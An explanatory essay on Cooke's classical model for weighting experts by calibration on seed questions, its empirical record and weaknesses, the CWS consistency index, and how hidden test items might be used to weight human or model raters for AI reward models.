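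The expert answers target questions, which the client needs answered, and seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the expert doesn't know them. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, suggest taking seed questions from unpublished data, forthcoming reports or new analyses of existing data. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their scores on them don't predict how well they answer questions in their own field.

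### Percentiles, accuracy and information

For each question, the expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. She should think the true value has a 5 per cent chance of being below the first number, a 50 per cent chance of being below the second and a 95 per cent chance of being below the third. The three numbers divide the possible values into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If she is well calibrated, the true answers to many questions will fall into the bins in roughly those proportions.

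Statistical accuracy measures how well the answers fit this pattern. If s_k is the share of the N seed questions whose true answer fell in bin k, then

T = 2N · Σ s_k · ln(s_k / p_k)

statistical accuracy = P(χ²₃ ≥ T)

where χ²₃ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, and an empty bin adds nothing to T. The result is a p-value, approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

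An expert could score well on this measure by giving very wide intervals, so the analyst also calculates how informative the percentiles are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If r_k is the share of this range that bin k covers, then

information = Σ p_k · ln(p_k / r_k), averaged over the questions

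The expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × information, if statistical accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise

The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for each target question. The analyst usually chooses the cutoff α that gives this combined distribution the best score on the seed questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight (Cooke, 2022, *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*).

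### A calibrated doctor and an overconfident one

Clara and Dev are doctors who answer ten seed questions about percentages in unpublished studies. One asks what percentage of patients missed a follow-up appointment. Clara's percentiles are 20, 30 and 45, Dev's are 50, 55 and 60, and the true answer is 33. The range for this question therefore runs from 20 to 60, and the analyst extends it to 16 to 64. Clara's bins cover 4, 10, 15 and 19 of these 48 points, so her information score is 0.38. Dev's cover 34, 5, 5 and 4, so his score is 1.16. Suppose each doctor's average score over all ten questions is the same as their score on this one.

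| | Clara | Dev |
|---|---|---|
| True answers below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and the 50th | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and the 95th | 5 | 3 |
| Above the 95th | 0 | 2 |
| T | 1.50 | 10.62 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.68 | 0.014 |
| Information | 0.38 | 1.16 |
| Accuracy × information | 0.26 | 0.016 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 94% | 6% |
| Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

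Dev is overconfident, since his 90 per cent intervals contained only five of the ten answers. He is three times as informative as Clara, but her statistical accuracy is almost 50 times his. To catch up, he would have to halve the width of his intervals about 28 times without missing any more answers. Cooke intended accuracy to dominate so that experts can't make up for poor calibration by sounding precise.

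### 530 experts and 580 seed questions

Most experts in real studies have scored low on statistical accuracy. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 and found that 87 experts scored above 0.05 and 233 scored lower. About a third scored below 0.0001. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of those experts scored below 0.05.

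All these experts were established in their fields, but their colleagues could not reliably have picked out the accurate ones. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of each other were related to experience and publications but not to performance. However, in about 80 per cent of the 33 studies, at least one expert was accurate enough to score above 0.05.

To test whether the weights help on new questions, Cooke and colleagues set them using 80 per cent of each study's seed questions and tested the combined distribution on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. In 42 of the 49 studies, performance weighting had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than equal weighting.

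Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower distributions. On the test questions, average statistical accuracy was 0.43 with performance weighting and 0.54 with equal weighting. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Colson and Cooke (2017) found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, making intervals about half as wide. A client who only wants to avoid overconfidence can do well with equal weights, because averaging experts who disagree produces a wide distribution.

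Performance weighting brought a smaller improvement in single best estimates. Cooke and colleagues compared several methods with averaging the experts' medians. They report that performance weighting reduced error by 65 per cent, but this figure comes from a ratio of errors of 1.65, so the actual reduction was 39 per cent. Combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave a ratio of 1.46, a reduction of 32 per cent. Weighting by performance reduced the remaining error by only about 12 per cent, and even that is probably an overestimate because the weights came from the same questions. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and using it. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of both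 combined distributions were close to 200.

The experts differed by more than chance would explain. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts had differed only by chance, the real panel's average accuracy should have been in the top 5 per cent of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it was in the top 5 per cent in 20. They estimate that the experts in about a fifth of the studies may not really have differed.

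Cooke helped write all these analyses of his own method, and other researchers' earlier results were less favourable. According to Colson and Cooke's 2017 paper, Robert Clemen found that performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a clear advantage in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others, a test that Colson and Cooke consider biased. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads and another gives it 20 per cent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast gives tails a 50 per cent chance. But if the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32 per cent chance.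 The objection is sound, but it doesn't explain every poor result. In a study labelled San Diego, performance weighting did worse than equal weighting whatever share of the seed questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

### Too few seed questions, and the wrong ones

Ten seed questions, the most common number, can reveal only large differences between experts. A well-calibrated expert's 90 per cent intervals have a 7 per cent chance of missing three or more of the ten answers. An expert whose intervals contain the truth only 70 per cent of the time has a 15 per cent chance of missing no more than one. The weights given to experts can also change greatly with the choice of questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using 13 questions at a time. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven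 of them received all the weight in some calculations and none in others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their tests support the method in general but not the particular weights in any one study.

Seed questions may also be related to each other. If several concern the same country's economy in the same year, one unexpected recession can make an expert wrong about all of them. The formula for statistical accuracy treats these as separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) simulated perfectly calibrated experts answering related questions, and up to 68 per cent of them scored below 0.05, when only 5 per cent should have. The paper also estimated that in three real social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones.

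Some experts who scored below 0.05 may therefore have been better calibrated than they appeared, but this is unlikely to explain most of the worst scores. If the seed questions in every study contained only half the information the formula assumes, an expert who scored below about 0.001 would still be below 0.05 after a correction. About a third of the experts in Colson and Cooke's collection scored below 0.0001.

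It is harder to know whether an expert who does well on the seed questions will also do well on the target question. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed the answers to target questions in only two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Nearly all the evidence is therefore about whether experts who do well on some seed questions also do well on other seed questions. Seed questions are also easiest to write in fields where experts get good feedback.

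In one of the studies, nine experts estimated how much invasive species arriving by ship had damaged fishing and other uses of the Great Lakes. The 13 seed questions were about quantities that government agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish caught commercially in 2006. The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 to less than 0.00000001, and the two best experts received all the weight. But the researchers needed to know what the catch would have been if ships had never brought those species, and an expert could be good at estimating the actual catch without knowing much about that. The choice of weights made little difference to the median estimates of damage, though equal weighting gave ranges 34 per cent wider on average.

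### An index that needs no answers

Where analysts can't find seed questions, they can still ask a judge to rate the same cases more than once. David Weiss and James Shanteau, who also compared the tasks of good and poor experts, proposed a measure based on this in *Empirical assessment of expertise* (2003). They argued that an expert must give different ratings to different cases and similar ratings to similar ones. Their Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau (CWS) index is

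CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination is usually the variance between a judge's average ratings of different cases, multiplied by the number of times the judge rated each one. Inconsistency is the variance between repeated ratings of the same case. An index near 1 means the judge's ratings differ between cases no more than random variation would produce.

Suppose the greengrocers Ada and Ben each score four melons twice, and Ben, who still judges by shine, is now more consistent than Ada.

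| Melon | Sugar content | Ada's scores | Ben's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5, 7 | 9, 9 |
| 2 | 9.4% | 4, 5 | 7, 6 |
| 3 | 11.6% | 8, 7 | 4, 4 |
| 4 | 9.0% | 3, 5 | 2, 3 |
| CWS index | | 4 | 65 |
| Correlation of average score with sugar | | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Ben's index is 16 times Ada's, although his scores have no relation to sugar. Replacing the sugar figures with any others would leave both indices unchanged, because the formula doesn't include them. With two ratings per case, the index is simply another way of expressing reliability, since the usual estimate of the correlation between a judge's first and second ratings is

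(CWS − 1) / (CWS + 1)

This is 0.60 for Ada and 0.97 for Ben. A rater who scored chatbot answers only by length would also have an excellent index. A language model that scores a given answer the same way every time has no inconsistency, so its index is infinite unless it gives every answer the same score.

Weiss and Shanteau called their index a partial definition of expertise. It has had some success where people were already using roughly the right rule. In later experiments, 20 students did mental arithmetic and 12 golfers putted at a target. Rankings by the index correlated with rankings by error at 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. But students know what addition means and golfers can see the target, so these tasks don't test what happens when a judge has learned the wrong rule.

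A low index is more informative than a high one. If a rater's index is 1.5 with two ratings per case, the reliability is 0.2, and a single rating's correlation with the criterion can't exceed √0.2, or about 0.45. Repeating some cases is therefore an easy way to find raters too inconsistent to be useful.

### Hidden test items for AI raters

AI developers could adapt seed questions by hiding comparisons with known answers among a rater's ordinary work. For a preference between two chatbot answers, they wouldn't need percentiles, only a count of how often the rater chose the correct one. If raters make independent errors and are right equally often whichever answer is better, the best weight for a rater who is right with probability p is

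ln(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Suppose one rater is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are each right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be right 79 per cent of the time. With these weights, the best rater always outvotes the other two, so the result is right 90 per cent of the time.

The developer would need many hidden items to estimate those probabilities. A rater who is right 60 per cent of the time has a 17 per cent chance of getting at least eight out of ten correct, but almost no chance of getting at least 80 out of 100. The weights can't correct an error that the hidden items don't test for, and items that check only whether raters are paying attention don't test their expertise. To detect the preference for confident answers that Hosking and colleagues found, a developer would have to include confident, wrong answers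 among the hidden items.

The hidden items would need regular replacement too. In Wen's experiment with reading questions, raters made more mistakes after the chatbot was trained against a reward model of their judgments, so a rater's score on the old chatbot's answers would have overstated their accuracy on the new one's. Questions whose correct answers are unpublished would be best, because a contractor who secretly consults a chatbot could do well on any question whose answer the chatbot has learned.

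Developers could apply Cooke's method almost unchanged to questions about what will happen to users. Before a trial of several replies to people in distress, clinicians could give percentiles for the share of users who will contact a helpline within a week of each reply. The developer could then score these forecasts against the trial's results and use the scores to weight the same clinicians' forecasts about untested replies. This would help with clinicians' disagreements about facts, but not about values.

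No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have scored the human raters behind a reward model on seed questions and then tested whether weighting the raters by their scores improved the model. The closest recent work, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), applies the idea to a panel of language models. The models gave probabilities for the possible answers to multiple-choice questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. In each subject, 20 per cent of the questions served as seeds and the rest as targets. The table shows the percentage of target questions each method answered correctly.

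| Method | Seven mixed models, MMLU | Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | Three strong models, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.5 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| Equal weights | 92.1 | 83.8 | 86.0 |
| Weights from seed questions | 94.3 | 87.8 | 88.0 |

The weights helped most when the models differed in quality. But on MMLU-Pro the mixed panel did no better than its best member, so using that model alone would have worked equally well. Zheng and Zhang call their weights "Cooke-style", but each weight is proportional to e^(average log probability given to the correct answer), and Cooke advises against using this kind of score to weight experts. He objects that adding up scores for individual questions can miss poor calibration. For example, a forecaster who gives heads a 50 per cent chance on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

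The seed and target questions in this experiment came from the same subjects in the same benchmark, so a model's skill had an unusually good chance of carrying over. Human raters' skill would have to carry over from answers that a developer can check to answers that nobody can check.
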